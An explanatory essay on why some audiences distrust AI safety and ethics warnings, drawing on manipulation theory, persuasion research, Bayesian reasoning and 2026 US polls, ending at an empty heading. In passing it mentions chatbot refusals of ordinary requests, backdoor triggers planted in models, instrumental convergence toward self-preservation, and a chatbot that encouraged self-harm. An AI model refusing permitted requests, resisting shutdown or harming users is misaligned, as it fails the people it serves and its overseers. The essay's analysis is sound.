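# Public distrust of AI safety and ethics language: why some audiences hear manipulation

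## What people mean by "AI safety" and "AI ethics"

"AI safety" usually means work to prevent harm from artificial intelligence systems, and "AI ethics" usually means work on fairness, bias, privacy, labour and accountability in how people build and use them. Companies, researchers, campaigners and governments use both terms to explain what they are doing about the risks of AI and what they want others to do. Some people distrust this language because they hear advertising in it, since a firm that calls its product dangerous also implies that it is powerful. Others hear large companies asking for rules that would shut out small ones, an attempt to control what people may say, or a distraction from harms AI already causes.

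These suspicions are hard to judge unless four questions are kept separate: whether a warning is true, whether the speaker believes it, whether the speaker gains from it, and whether the audience trusts the speaker. A company can profit from a warning that is both true and sincere, and a campaigner with nothing to gain can be wrong. But much of the confusion starts earlier, with the terms "AI safety" and "AI ethics" themselves.

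### Three senses of "safety"

In everyday use, AI safety often means limits that a company builds into a product. For example, a chatbot may refuse to explain how to make a weapon, or a filter may screen users' messages and the chatbot's replies. Developers call these limits guardrails, but campaigners and politicians use the same word for laws and institutions. When Dan Hendrycks, the director of the Center for AI Safety, called on people to "put guardrails in place" in the center's *AI Extinction Statement Press Release* (2023), he meant institutions and global action.

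Many researchers use "AI safety" to mean preventing a catastrophe in which AI kills great numbers of people or escapes human control. The philosophers Harding and Kirk-Giannini (2025) show in *What Is AI Safety?* how easily the field shifts between this sense and a broader one. Many researchers would agree that the term covers any harm from AI, yet the field's mission statements and research agendas are often only or mainly about disaster. Even Wikipedia's article starts with accidents and misuse before turning to a special concern with existential risk (roughly, the risk of human extinction). Other writers narrow the term to safety engineering, the discipline of finding and reducing hazards in engineered systems. Harding and Kirk-Giannini favor the broad sense because it would put work on bias and privacy in the same field as work on catastrophe and let people judge each effort on its merits.

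That is a proposal about how researchers should talk. With the present mixture of meanings, a lay listener who agreed that products shouldn't hurt people may unfortunately find that the speaker has counted this as agreement about the risk of human extinction.

Specialists use a third term, security, for protection against attackers. In *AI Safety vs. AI Security*, the computer scientists Lin, Sun and Shroff (2025) distinguish safety from security by intent, with safety covering unintended harm and security covering deliberate attack. They give the example of a checksum, a short number computed from a message that lets the recipient detect accidental corruption on a noisy line. An attacker can alter the message and compute a new checksum to match, so stopping one requires a secret key. Similarly, a self-driving car may drive well in ordinary traffic and still be easy for a hacker to hijack.

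Officials don't observe this distinction. As Lin and colleagues point out, the *International AI Safety Report* of 2025 counts malicious use, such as cyberattacks and disinformation, as a safety problem. An official who speaks of "AI safety" may therefore be thinking of a hostile state stealing a model, while the audience thinks of a chatbot that won't swear.

### What "ethics" covers

Jobin, Ienca and Vayena (2019) collected 84 sets of ethical guidelines for AI. No principle appeared in all of them, but five appeared in more than half: transparency (73 documents); justice and fairness (68); non-maleficence, or avoiding harm (60); responsibility (60); and privacy (47). However, the documents differed on what each principle meant and how to put it into practice.

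Academic work under the two labels differs in subject. *Bridging the Gap in the Responsible AI Divides* (Gyevnár and Kasirzadeh, 2026) compared 1,775 papers from the two main AI ethics conferences with 1,780 papers on AI safety. Only the ethics papers covered racial disparity, injustice, facial recognition and the lack of any way to appeal an automated decision. The vocabulary of catastrophic risk and of backdoor attacks (hidden triggers planted in a model) appeared only in the safety papers. Both sets of papers addressed how to explain the way models reach their outputs, weak governance and, increasingly, malicious use.

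Ethics also covers questions that have little to do with preventing harm, so a system could injure nobody and still fail ethically. Harding and Kirk-Giannini list several such questions: who holds power over AI and by what right, what justice requires for people a system has already wronged, and whether people deserve an explanation of a decision for its own sake.

AI safety and AI ethics overlap, and researchers differ on which includes the other. Jobin and colleagues placed safety within ethics, under the principle of non-maleficence. Harding and Kirk-Giannini favour a broad definition of safety that includes much of ethics.

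### One refusal, heard several ways

Suppose someone asks a chatbot for classic jokes and it refuses. The request comes from an experiment in *Let Them Down Easy!* (Zheng, Hu and colleagues, 2025), which paired identically worded requests with either an innocent motive (a humorist compiling a coffee-table book) or a bad one (finding jokes to turn against some group). An engineer at the company would call the refusal safety, in the product sense. A campaigner worried about extinction might consider it irrelevant. A security specialist would want to know whether a user could persuade the chatbot to answer anyway, while the humorist would learn only that a company disapproves of the question.

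The way chatbots phrase refusals encourages that last reading. In *You Shouldn't Have Asked*, Li, Wang and colleagues (2026) put 200 harmful requests to 16 models and classified the reasons the models gave for refusing. In 70% of refusals, the model gave an ethical reason, saying the request was harmful, improper or illegal. Another 23% gave no reason, 6% cited the company's rules and 1% cited inability. An ethical reason implies that the person asking is at fault, rather than that the company has set a limit. OpenAI and Anthropic models released in early 2024 apologised in more than 90% of refusals, but by early 2026 the rate had fallen to between 0 and 4%. The requests were about things like violent crime, so the figures don't show how chatbots treat people who want jokes, and the study covered the text of refusals, not how users took them. Still, *Longitudinal Monitoring of LLM Content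 Moderation of Social Issues* (2025) treats refusals as involving moral judgment as well as technical denial.

Irritation at a refusal, however, is weak evidence that someone objects to the ethics behind it. The 480 participants in the experiment by Zheng and colleagues preferred full compliance regardless of the motive they had been assigned, and giving general information without usable detail cut negative reactions by more than half compared with a flat refusal. *When AI Says "I Am Unable to Answer"* (Nahar, Lee and colleagues, 2026) tested refusals unrelated to morality, in which the system declined to answer and, in some versions, explained that it lacked information or had found conflicting information. The 599 participants were more satisfied with false answers than with refusals, even though they rated the false answers as less accurate than true ones. Some of what sounds like hostility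 to "safety" is probably dislike of being refused.

### Who speaks, and what they stand to gain or lose

AI companies have the most obvious interests. *Developing Future Human-Centered Smart Cities* (2020) gives the usual account, which is that corporate ethics guidelines calm critics and improve a firm's image with customers. Critics cited by Jobin and colleagues suspect that companies also use them to avoid regulation altogether. But at least some safety limits lose a company business. Kireyev (2026), in *RAW*, compared near-identical prompts that the same chatbot had sometimes refused and sometimes answered. For about half of the models with enough data for a precise estimate, a refusal lowered the chance that the user would send another message by 3 to 17 percentage points; for the rest there was no clear effect. This is hard to reconcile with the idea that safety is only salesmanship,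 although a reputation for safety may make up for the loss elsewhere.

Academic researchers compete for money, standing and attention. Harding and Kirk-Giannini observe that the boundary of a field affects who counts as an expert and whose concerns reach policymakers, so academics have a stake in what "AI safety" means. Academics and other specialists also disagree with one another. *Why do Experts Disagree on Existential Risk and P(doom)?* (2025) reports a survey of 111 AI experts in which 78% agreed that technical researchers should be concerned about catastrophic risks, but only 21% had heard of "instrumental convergence", the prediction that advanced systems with different goals would pursue common sub-goals such as self-preservation. Researchers who raise alarms also risk their credibility if the alarms prove false.

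Safety campaigners depend on donors and public attention, and both are easier to get when people take the danger seriously. That gives campaigners a reason to stress the danger, whether or not it is real. Ethics researchers want the same attention for present harms, and Gyevnár and Kasirzadeh describe the rivalry between the camps as partly a struggle over scarce attention and funding. The two groups rarely work together. In *Mind the Gap! Pathways Towards Unifying AI Safety and Ethics Research*, Roytburg and Miller (2025) found that 83% of co-authorship links joined researchers in the same camp.

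Governments can win votes and authority by promising protection, but they can also lose investment or fall behind a rival country if that protection slows their own industry. A government that uses AI for policing or war also has reason to prefer definitions of safety that don't cover those uses.

The categories overlap. Atoosa Kasirzadeh, for example, studies the divide between ethics and safety, lists affiliations with both a university and Google DeepMind, and signed the best-known public warning about extinction.

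### From principles to warnings

Many companies published AI ethics principles in the late 2010s. *Linking Artificial Intelligence Principles* (2018) lists principles from DeepMind (2017) and from Google, Microsoft and Sony (all 2018), alongside the Asilomar principles, which the non-profit Future of Life Institute issued in 2017. Of the 84 documents that Jobin and colleagues gathered, 88% appeared after 2016. Private companies wrote 19 and government agencies 18.

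The tone changed on 30 May 2023, when the Center for AI Safety published its one-sentence *Statement on AI Risk*. Its signatories declared that "mitigating the risk of extinction from AI should be a global priority alongside other ...". According to the preamble, the purpose was to make severe risks easier to discuss and to show how many experts took them seriously. Geoffrey Hinton and Yoshua Bengio, two of the most cited computer scientists, signed. So did the heads of three leading AI companies (Sam Altman of OpenAI, Demis Hassabis of Google DeepMind and Dario Amodei of Anthropic), but leaders of Meta did not. Other signatories included Bill Gates, the US congressman Ted Lieu and the environmental writer Bill McKibben.

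The sentence includes no probability, date, mechanism or proposal for a particular law. Its brevity let people who disagreed about most other things sign together. It also let chief executives sign without promising to do anything differently, which has given sceptics grounds for criticism ever since.

In 2025 the word "safety" fell out of political favor, and the British and American governments dropped it from the names of their AI institutes. In 2026 leaders and employees of the largest AI companies again publicly warned about the systems they were building.

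### How to read the evidence

A poll records what a sample of people answer to a particular question at a particular time. For a random sample of *n* people, the margin of error at the usual 95% confidence level is at most 1.96 × √(0.25/*n*). That is about 3 percentage points for 1,000 people and about 7 for a subgroup of 200, so a small gap between young Republicans and young Democrats, for example, may be noise. The formula assumes random selection. *What Does the Public Think About AI?* (Dreksler, Law and colleagues, 2025) reports that of 112 studies of opinion on AI, only 18% drew random samples, while 43% recruited people online with no quotas or adjustments.

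People also answer questions about things they have never considered. In 2022 the polling company Ipsos asked about a politician it had invented, and 12% of respondents claimed to know at least a fair amount about the candidate. A "don't know" option helps, but Dreksler and colleagues found that only 11% of the AI survey questions in their database offered one. So if 8% of people in a poll call AI warnings a hoax, very few of them may hold that view.

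Wording distorts survey results as much as sampling does. Dreksler, Clare and colleagues (2025), in *What the public thinks about AI and the implications for governance*, warn that small differences in terminology can produce vastly different answers. They also cite a July 2023 survey in which 41% of US voters preferred international regulation of AI and 24% preferred national regulation. Those voters had first read arguments for each side, which others tend to leave out when they repeat the figures. Selective quotation can mislead even when the question was fair. In one British survey, 43% of adults, the largest group, thought AI's risks and benefits were equal, while 28% saw more risks and 14% saw more benefits. Quoting only the last two figures makes the country sound pessimistic.

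A survey experiment tests whether a text changes people's answers. Researchers randomly assign respondents different texts, such as a warning signed by a company or the same warning signed by a professor, and compare the average answers. Because the assignment is random, a difference larger than the margin of error is an effect of the text. That margin is wider than in a simple poll, at about 6 points for 1,000 people split into two groups. The result applies to those texts, read once by people who had agreed to read them. Outside the experiment, people choose what to read, hear the other side's reply, and forget what they read.

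In a dial test, a small group listens to a speech or an advertisement and turns a dial up or down as it plays. Campaign consultants like the method because it shows the exact phrase at which listeners' reactions improve or worsen. But a few dozen people can't represent a country, and without a comparison group, consultants can't tell whether listeners were reacting to the phrase, the voice or the preceding sentence. A favorable reaction during the test also doesn't mean that anyone will believe the claim a week later.

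For all three methods, it matters who paid for the research. Dreksler and colleagues point to medicine, where industry-funded research more often reaches conclusions that favour industry, and note that political pollsters generally keep their findings on AI private. A company or campaign that publishes a favourable dial test may have run several others that it didn't publish.

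## What it takes for a warning to be manipulative

People often infer that a speaker who gains from a warning about AI is manipulating them. On most philosophical definitions, the speaker's gain doesn't by itself make the warning manipulative.

### Defining manipulation

Philosophers usually place manipulation between rational persuasion and coercion, but they disagree about how to define it. According to the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *The Ethics of Manipulation* (2018), most definitions treat it as influence that bypasses a person's reasoning, as a kind of trickery, or as a kind of pressure.

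One well-known account defines manipulation as hidden influence. That fits subliminal advertising but not nagging or guilt trips, which people notice. Another account requires the manipulator's intention to be hidden. This is close to what people mean when they accuse AI companies of using safety talk for some undisclosed purpose, but it also misses familiar cases. *Manipulation in Politics* (Noggle 2021) gives the example of the "Daisy" advertisement from the 1964 US presidential election, in which a nuclear explosion interrupts a small child counting flowers. Many people consider it a classic case of manipulation, yet it was obvious that its makers wanted viewers to vote against Barry Goldwater.

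The trickery approach is the most useful for judging warnings. The philosopher Robert Noggle set out an influential form of it in *Manipulative Actions* (1996). He holds that there are ideals for people's beliefs, desires and emotions: a belief should be true, attention should go to what matters for the decision at hand, and an emotion should suit the facts. To manipulate people is to try to move them away from these ideals. Noggle judges this by the manipulator's own view of what the other person ought to believe or feel, even if that view is wrong. His first reason is the parallel with lying, since someone who asserts what he disbelieves is lying even if it turns out to be true. His second is that a rule against manipulation would be useless if people couldn't tell when they were breaking it.

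Lying is one form of manipulation, but a person can manipulate without saying anything false. Noggle gives the example of charities that collect money for a good cause without disclosing that most of it goes on overheads, including large salaries. Red herrings can also be true. Sincere error, however, isn't manipulation. Just as an eccentric who sincerely preaches that the earth is flat isn't lying, someone who sincerely spreads a baseless fear isn't manipulating anyone, though he may deserve blame for believing it.

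Honest persuasion can be emotional. Noggle would say you haven't manipulated me if you describe starving children in vivid detail so that I give their suffering the weight you think it deserves. Government campaigns that try to instill a healthy fear of smoking aren't manipulative either. Self-interest isn't part of the definition, so a dentist who tells a patient that a rotten tooth needs filling isn't manipulating the patient, even though she earns money from the filling.

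One worry about Noggle's account is that it lets sincere people off too lightly. The philosopher Gillian Brock asked Noggle about an advertiser who believes in the product and sells it by non-rational means. Noggle accepted that the advertiser may be doing something wrong but isn't manipulating anyone. Others require less for manipulation. As the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy describes Marcia Baron's view, people can manipulate others by aiming to get their way while being reckless about the means. Michael Klenk similarly counts influence as manipulative if the speaker disregards whether the method shows people any real reasons. A press office that tested ten warnings and released whichever got the most attention, without asking whether it was accurate, would be manipulating people by Baron's and Klenk's standards, but possibly not by Noggle's.

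It also isn't clear whose beliefs decide whether a company's warning is manipulative, since dozens of people may work on a single message. Noggle discusses this problem in connection with campaign advertisements. At a company, for example, a researcher may sincerely draft a warning that an executive approves to get press coverage.

### Four speakers

Suppose the founder of an AI company believes that systems like hers could kill a great many people. She says so in public, which makes her product look powerful and helps her raise money. On Noggle's account, she isn't manipulating anyone, because she wants her listeners to believe what she believes.

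She might still fail a stricter test from the political theorist Keith Dowding, which requires honest persuaders to offer only reasons that convince them and to arouse only fears that they share on the same grounds. Noggle illustrates this with a politician who opposes immigration because immigrants may one day vote for the other party, but who tells voters to fear immigrant crime. Likewise, if the founder supports a licensing law mainly because it would burden her rivals, but talks publicly only about catastrophe, she is offering a reason that isn't hers, even if she sincerely believes in the catastrophe. She also manipulates people if she deliberately hides her financial stake from them, as the charities do with their overheads.

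Suppose a founder thinks the danger is nonsense but warns about it for publicity, and the danger turns out to be real. He has lied, and by Noggle's definition he has manipulated his audience, even though they end up with a true belief. Some philosophers, including Jason Hanna, wouldn't call this manipulation because they require the belief to be faulty in fact, not just in the speaker's eyes. Anne Barnhill thinks ordinary usage is inconsistent on this point. Under either definition, exposing the founder as a fraud would not reduce the danger.

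An unpaid scientist privately puts the chance of catastrophe at 5% but tells a television audience that it is 50%, because he wants them to act. He gains nothing, and it is manipulation all the same. His good intentions bear only on whether he was justified. Few philosophers think that manipulation is always wrong on balance; the standard counterexample is an interrogator who manipulates a terrorist into revealing where a bomb is. But the interrogator has no honest alternative that would work in time. The scientist could have said 5% and argued that 5% is far too high. (If he really believed the 50%, on poor evidence, he would be mistaken and not manipulative, unless he had been reckless in Baron's sense.)

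The hardest case is a campaigner who picks the most frightening true example she can find, such as a chatbot that encouraged a user to hurt himself, and tells every audience about it. If she thinks people neglect a rare but serious harm and wants them to give it due weight, she is doing what the person describing the starving children did. If she knows the case is very unusual and hopes her listeners will take it as typical, she is using a true story to mislead them.

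She might reply that every speaker has to choose some example. Defenders of "nudges", small changes in how officials or firms present a choice, argue similarly that a surgeon must quote either a survival rate or a death rate, and so may as well quote the one that helps. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy responds with the example of a passenger on a packed subway train who can't avoid bumping into people, but still isn't entitled to shove a rival for a job out of the door as it closes. The campaigner, at least, can easily fix the problem by saying how common such cases are.

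These verdicts all depend on what the speaker thinks, which the audience can't see. Noggle concedes that to know whether Smith is manipulating Jones into anger, an observer would need to know how angry Smith thinks Jones should be, how angry Smith thinks Jones already is, and what effect Smith expects to have. We can seldom know this about strangers, though we can often see who stands to gain.

### Why listeners look for motives

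Friestad and Wright (1994) argued in *The Persuasion Knowledge Model* that research on persuasion had ignored what ordinary people know about it. In their model, people learn over time about persuaders' goals and tactics, and use this knowledge to cope with attempts to influence them. The knowledge includes beliefs about which tactics work and which are fair. Their subject was consumers and marketers, but Isaac and Calder (2025) report in *Thirty years of persuasion knowledge research* that the idea has since inspired work in many other fields. Someone who has heard years of sales pitches will apply this knowledge to a chief executive's warning about AI.

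Campbell and Kirmani found in 2000, according to the course notes *Persuasion and attitude change*, that whether people infer an ulterior motive depends on how easily one comes to mind and how much mental capacity they have to spare. *Vigilant Against Manipulation* compared people focused on avoiding losses with people focused on making gains. The two groups rated brands alike when signs of manipulative intent were either glaring or almost absent. But when researchers first primed suspicion, the gain-focused people reacted like the more wary loss-focused ones. The experiments were about brands, so it is only a guess that a news story calling AI warnings "hype" would prime its readers in the same way.

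Advertisers know that people check whether a speaker has a stake in what they say, and some try to hide theirs. According to a Macmillan psychology textbook, agencies have paid writers to pose online as delighted customers and to insert typos to sound like ordinary people.

If an obvious stake makes a speaker less persuasive, arguing against one's own interest should help. In a 1966 experiment by Walster, Aronson and Abrahams, described in Rozenberg Quarterly's *Being Human Chapter 8 Persuasion*, a criminal who argued for stronger law enforcement was very persuasive. In her thesis, *Generality of the causal inference mediation of opinion change* (1978), the psychologist Wendy Wood lists this among a group of studies in which speakers who took a position that didn't fit their character or situation generally seemed more honest, and changed more minds, than speakers who said what everyone expected.

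Wood also describes a more revealing experiment, which she ran with Alice Eagly and Shelly Chaiken and published in 1978. Participants read about a small western town whose main company was polluting the river. The company could change its waste disposal quickly and risk financial trouble, or change it gradually and risk ruining the river for good. The researchers wrote the description to leave readers neutral at the start. A lawyer running for mayor then gave a speech in favor of the environment. Some participants learned whether his past ties were to industrial or environmental interests. Others learned whether he was speaking to company workers or to a group of environmentalists and businessmen who depended on tourism.

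The lawyer was less persuasive whenever he took the position participants expected. When he had worked for environmental interests, participants thought him sincere but discounted what he said, because they assumed his background had distorted his view of the facts. When he was addressing environmentalists, participants thought him insincere, because he might be telling the audience what it wanted to hear. Eagly, Wood and Chaiken called the first a knowledge bias and the second a reporting bias. AI founders can attract both suspicions. A critic may think that people who start AI companies tend to overrate what AI can do, or that a founder is saying whatever sells.

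More recent work also separates bias from dishonesty. Courthouse News reports an experiment in which 169 undergraduates read an invented story about aid workers deciding where to send help. One of the workers, Roger, recommended a place called Rutu. According to Science 2.0's *Fake News or Just Bias Different From Our Own*, students who learned that Roger had a previous connection to Rutu found his suggestion less credible but still considered him trustworthy, expert and likable. Wallace, one of the researchers, compares him to a grandmother whom nobody suspects of lying when she says her grandson is the best soccer player around.

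Audiences may correct more for a speaker's bias when the speaker is an expert. In *Source Credibility in Social Judgment*, Birnbaum and Stegner (1979) asked people to value used cars using estimates from the buyer's friends, the seller's friends and neutral parties, whose knowledge of cars varied. The source's bias had a larger effect when the source was an expert. They proposed that people adjust a biased estimate up or down to correct for the bias, and then weigh it. If warnings work the same way, an audience will correct a founder's alarm heavily because she knows the technology so well. A speaker who expects this correction then has a reason to exaggerate.

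Wood notes that some experiments found no advantage in arguing against interest, perhaps because participants had never formed the expectation that the speaker was supposed to defy. In one study, a speaker who said the expected thing lost a little credibility but was just as persuasive as a speaker participants knew nothing about. Wood also suggests that the advantage may disappear when a claim is very far from what listeners already believe. They may then refuse to believe that the facts are the speaker's reason and look for another explanation, which plausibly describes how many people first react to talk of human extinction.

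### How much a suspect warning is worth

A listener can use Bayes' rule, the standard formula for updating a belief on new evidence, to work out how much a speaker's motive should matter. Suppose she thinks a certain danger has a 10% chance of being real. An expert with nothing to gain has an 80% chance of warning about it if it is real and a 10% chance if it isn't. In 1,000 such cases, the danger would be real in 100, and the expert would warn in 80 of them. The expert would also give 90 false alarms in the other 900. So 80 of the 170 warnings would be correct, and a listener who hears one should raise her belief from 10% to about 47%.

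Now suppose the warning comes from a founder who gains from sounding powerful. He too would warn with probability 80% if the danger were real, but he would also warn with probability 60% if it weren't. In 1,000 cases, 100 of them with real danger, he would give 80 correct warnings and 540 false alarms, so the listener's belief should rise only from 10% to 80/620, or about 13%.

In general, the listener multiplies her odds by the ratio between the two probabilities:

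new odds = old odds × P(warning if real) / P(warning if not real)

A belief of 10% is odds of 1 to 9. Multiplying those odds by the expert's ratio of 8 gives 8 to 9, and multiplying them by the founder's ratio of 4/3 gives 4 to 27.

The listener is right to give the founder's warning much less weight than the expert's, but it still raises her belief slightly. Even if the founder would say the same thing whether or not the danger existed, the ratio would be 1 and her belief would stay at 10%, not fall. A listener who reasons "he profits from saying this, so it must be false" commits the genetic fallacy, judging a claim true or false by where it came from.

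A warning is evidence against the danger only if the speaker is more likely to give it when the danger is absent. This could happen if companies with truly dangerous products keep quiet for fear of regulators, and only those with harmless ones boast of the risk. If the founder would warn with probability 30% when the danger is real and 60% when it isn't, the listener's belief should fall to about 5%. But the listener would need some reason to think that companies behave this way, and the profit motive alone isn't enough.

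Listeners are often unsure about a speaker's motives. Suppose a listener thinks a founder is equally likely to be as scrupulous as the expert above or as self-serving as the founder above. She should expect false alarms 35% of the time, and the warning should raise her belief to about 20%. Two people who start with the same view of AI and hear the same warning can therefore reasonably end up with different beliefs because they trust the speaker differently. Warnings from many people with the same motive also add less evidence than independent warnings would. If five founders all gain from sounding powerful, the listener learns little from the fifth that she hadn't learned from the first.

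All this applies when the listener is taking somebody's word. If the founder presents an argument or a test result that others can check, the listener can examine it directly, and the founder's motive matters much less. Whether people do so depends on how much they care. In an experiment reported in *Heuristic Versus Systematic Information Processing* (Chaiken, 1980), students read a message with either two or six arguments from a likable or an unlikable speaker. Those who expected to discuss the topic later were swayed by the number of arguments and not by the speaker's likability, while the others went more by the speaker. Most people will never have to defend a view on AI risk, so they have little reason to judge the argument instead of the speaker.

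Hovland and Weiss (1951), in *The Influence of Source Credibility on Communication Effectiveness*, found that people at first discounted material from untrustworthy sources but later accepted it as they stopped connecting it with the source. A warning that an audience dismisses as a sales pitch today may have more influence in a month, even though the audience has learned nothing new about whether it is true.

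### When a warning costs the speaker something

A founder whose word carries little weight can try to back it with a costly signal, an act that wouldn't be worthwhile for someone who didn't mean it. The economist Michael Spence used this idea in the 1970s to explain why employers value degrees. If studying is harder for less able workers, fewer of them will find a degree worth the effort, so employers can treat a degree as evidence of ability even if the course taught nothing useful.

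Acting on a warning shows that it is sincere only if the action costs more than a bluffer would gain, but not more than a believer would accept. Suppose looking powerful is worth $100 million to a founder, and holding back a new product would cost him $300 million. He would lose $200 million overall by holding it back if he only wanted publicity, but he might still do it if he believed that releasing the product could cause a disaster.

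Suppose there is a 40% chance that the founder would both warn and hold back the product if the danger were real, and a 5% chance if it weren't. In 1,000 cases that makes 40 correct warnings and 45 false alarms, so the listener's belief should rise to 47%, as it did for the disinterested expert. The founder is less likely to do both than just to warn, but how much the belief should change depends only on the ratio of the two probabilities, which is again 8.

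The calculation assumes that holding the product back has a real cost. If the product wasn't ready anyway, a bluffer loses nothing by holding it back and will do so too. If the 5% rises to 30%, the listener's belief is back at 13%. Outsiders rarely know what a company would have earned, and a visible sacrifice may bring other benefits, such as a good reputation with regulators.

Even a real sacrifice shows only that the speaker is sincere. A founder who never bluffs might come to believe in the danger with probability 80% if it were real and 50% if it weren't, because the people who start AI companies are those who expect AI to transform the world. This is the knowledge bias that participants suspected in the lawyer with an environmental past. If she warns whenever she believes in the danger, her warning should raise the listener's belief only to about 15%, and a sacrifice that proves only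 her sincerity can't raise it further.

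## What American polls show about belief in the warnings and trust in the speakers

In September 2026 a researcher quit Anthropic and accused the company of "gambling with our lives". Its chief executive, Dario Amodei, then called on the leading American AI companies to slow down together, and Sam Altman of OpenAI and Elon Musk endorsed the idea. President Trump dismissed the fears. While the argument was still in the news, the London firm Public First polled 2,064 American adults online for Politico on 13–15 September. It asked them, among other things, whether AI leaders who give such warnings mean them.

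The Express Tribune's *Majority of Americans see risk AI could destroy humanity* (2026) reports that about half of Americans polled said leaders who warn that AI could kill humanity believe it. Another 26% said the warnings are marketing, meant to make AI products seem more powerful or important, and roughly a quarter gave neither answer.

The two answers can overlap, but a respondent who thinks a warning is both sincere and good publicity has to pick one. Some of the 26% presumably think the leaders are lying, while others may think only that publicity is their main aim. Some of the half who chose sincerity may also think the leaders benefit greatly from the warnings.

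### Belief in the danger

In the same poll, 17% of respondents were almost certain that advanced AI could destroy humanity, 20% called the risk significant and 26% called it moderate, for a total of 63%. Landymore (2026), in *The Majority of Americans Are Now Terrified of AI*, adds that 22% thought the risk very small or nonexistent. He concludes that the public mostly believes what AI leaders say, and that those who doubt the leaders' sincerity seem to be a loud minority.

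That is roughly right about the danger, but it may overstate how persuasive the leaders are. If 63% of people see at least a moderate risk and about 50% think the leaders are sincere, then at least 13% see the risk without believing the leaders are sincere. They may have got the idea from scientists, films or using the products. Ron Theusch, a Minnesota truck driver who spoke to the Associated Press for Fortune's *64% of Americans think AI is moving too fast* (2026), brought up *The Terminator* to explain his worries about control.

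How many Americans "believe the warnings" depends heavily on the question. Quinnipiac University Poll's *The Age Of Artificial Intelligence* (2026), released on 30 September, found that 73% of respondents were very or somewhat concerned that future AI could threaten human survival. But Jain's *25% of voters think AI could end humanity and don't care* (2026) reports that only 27% of registered voters called human extinction from AI likely in a poll that the magazine The Argument ran between 29 May and 3 June. Some of the gap may be due to the September news. Much of it is probably due to wording, because people can reasonably be concerned about a disaster they consider unlikely. Someone who puts the chance of extinction at 5%, for example, could truthfully say both that she is very concerned and that extinction isn't likely.

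Americans also worry more about people misusing AI than about AI acting by itself. Quinnipiac's respondents chose "AI being used by humans to do harm to humanity" over harm by autonomous AI agents by 52% to 33%. An official or founder who talks only about loss of control is therefore talking about what most of the audience considers the lesser worry.

Voters are less divided by party over these beliefs than the politicians' quarrel suggests. In the Politico poll, 70% of Kamala Harris's 2024 voters saw at least a moderate risk to humanity, as did 60% of Trump's, although Trump himself plays down the danger. If the sample included about 650 voters for each candidate, the margin of error on the difference would be about 5 points, so the 10-point gap is probably real. Landymore reports that the "almost certain" group was evenly split between Harris and Trump voters.

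Harris and Trump voters differ more over what to do. Harris voters were more likely than Trump voters to want to pause development because AI is already "good enough" (58% to 44%), and less likely to want to keep building (28% to 40%).

### Sincere, and still not trusted

Quinnipiac also asked how much people trust the leaders of AI companies. Of the respondents, 74% had little or no trust (45% answered "not at all" and 29% "not so much"), while 21% answered "some" and 3% "a lot". Only two weeks earlier, about half of Public First's respondents had said that AI leaders believe their own warnings.

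If both results held in a single population, at least 24% of people would both distrust the leaders and think them sincere, because the 74% who distrust them and the 50% who think them sincere add up to 124%. The overlap could be as large as 50%, if everyone who thinks the leaders sincere also distrusts them.

This is only an illustration, since nobody asked the same people both questions. "About half" is also a loose figure, and if it were 47%, the minimum would fall to 21%. Public First asked about AI leaders who give warnings, while Quinnipiac asked about the leaders of AI companies in general, some of whom give none. And if the same people had been asked both questions, those who had just called the leaders sincere might have rated them slightly more trustworthy to be consistent.

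People can consistently believe a warning and distrust the person giving it. In *An Integrative Model of Organizational Trust* (1995), the management scholars Roger Mayer, James Davis and David Schoorman defined trust as a willingness to be vulnerable to someone whose actions you can't control. They argued that it depends on three judgments: ability (whether the person is competent at the matter in hand), benevolence (whether they care about you), and integrity (whether they keep to principles you accept). Sincerity is only one part of integrity. A driver who admits he is drunk is honest and right about the danger, but passengers still shouldn't trust him to drive.

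Sincerity may even make matters worse. A founder who only pretends that her product is dangerous is dishonest but, in her own view, not reckless. If she truly believes that it might kill everyone and keeps building it, many people will feel that she is breaking a more important principle than honesty. The researcher who left Anthropic made this complaint when he said that the people building the technology "earnestly believe that it could kill us all".

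She might reply that others would build it anyway, less carefully. A listener who accepts that may trust her more than her rivals, but the argument depends on a good deal of trust in her ability and goodwill, and Americans seem to doubt the goodwill in particular. In April 2025, 5% of respondents to the Quinnipiac University Poll (2025) said the people leading AI represent their interests, and 37% said they don't. In *Few Americans have confidence in tech company leaders*, published by the Pew Research Center in December 2026, Ludwig (2026) reported that few Americans trust those leaders to act in the public's best interests.

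Questions about responsible conduct, which combine all three judgments, get similar answers. The University of Georgia's *Pew Study Finds Americans Fear AI's Societal Impact* reports that 59% had little or no confidence that American companies would develop AI responsibly. In a Gallup and Bentley University survey reported by Semafor, 27% trusted businesses to use AI responsibly.

### How well people know the speakers

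In Quinnipiac's 2025 poll, 54% of respondents sensibly said they didn't know enough about the people leading AI to judge. Navigator Research's *Americans Are Divided on AI but Few Approve of Trump’s Handling* (2026) reports that 65% of Americans were unfamiliar with Altman and 83% with Amodei. That survey ran on 1–5 October 2026, a few weeks after Amodei's call for a slowdown had made national news.

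Six percent of respondents viewed Amodei favorably and 12% unfavorably, so two-thirds of those with an opinion disliked him. That share was 63% for Altman (13% favorable, 22% unfavorable), 61% for Musk (36% and 56%) and 66% for Mark Zuckerberg of Meta (27% and 53%). Amodei has done more than the others to make warnings part of his public image, but people who had heard of him liked him no better. However, those people were a small and unusual group, and the differences among the four men are too small to mean much.

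Most people who say they distrust "the leaders of AI companies" must therefore be judging a type, probably based on the technology bosses they do know, rather than the record of the man who wrote the essay. Musk and Zuckerberg are the obvious candidates, and opinion of Musk is strongly partisan. Republicans who liked him outnumbered those who didn't by 31 percentage points, even though he was unpopular with the public overall. A Republican who pictured Musk when Public First asked about "AI leaders" may have answered quite differently from one who pictured Altman.

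### Scientists

Scientists working on AI may not be better messengers, even though many of them have less to sell. In a 2025 *PNAS Nexus* article, Dror Walter and colleagues found that Americans viewed AI scientists more negatively than climate scientists or scientists in general. The main reason was that people doubted AI scientists' prudence and worried that their work would have unintended consequences. This is again a complaint about conduct, and people can make it without thinking that AI scientists are lying.

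Walter and colleagues also found that views of AI scientists were less divided by party than views of climate scientists. This helps anyone who wants a warning to reach both sides, but it may not last. A University of Wisconsin–Madison survey (2026) found that trust in scientists on AI differed by party. Its respondents wanted public debate on AI policy to focus somewhat more on science (57%) than on the public's values (42%), so they did not want to leave the matter to experts alone.

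Older evidence suggests that Americans trust universities more than companies to develop AI. Baobao Zhang and Allan Dafoe surveyed 2,000 American adults in 2018 and found that people most trusted university researchers and the US military to develop AI in the public interest. About half of respondents had at least a fair amount of confidence in each. They had slightly less confidence in technology companies and non-profits, and the least in Facebook. Much has changed since the survey, which used OpenAI as its example of a non-profit.

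### Government and the parties

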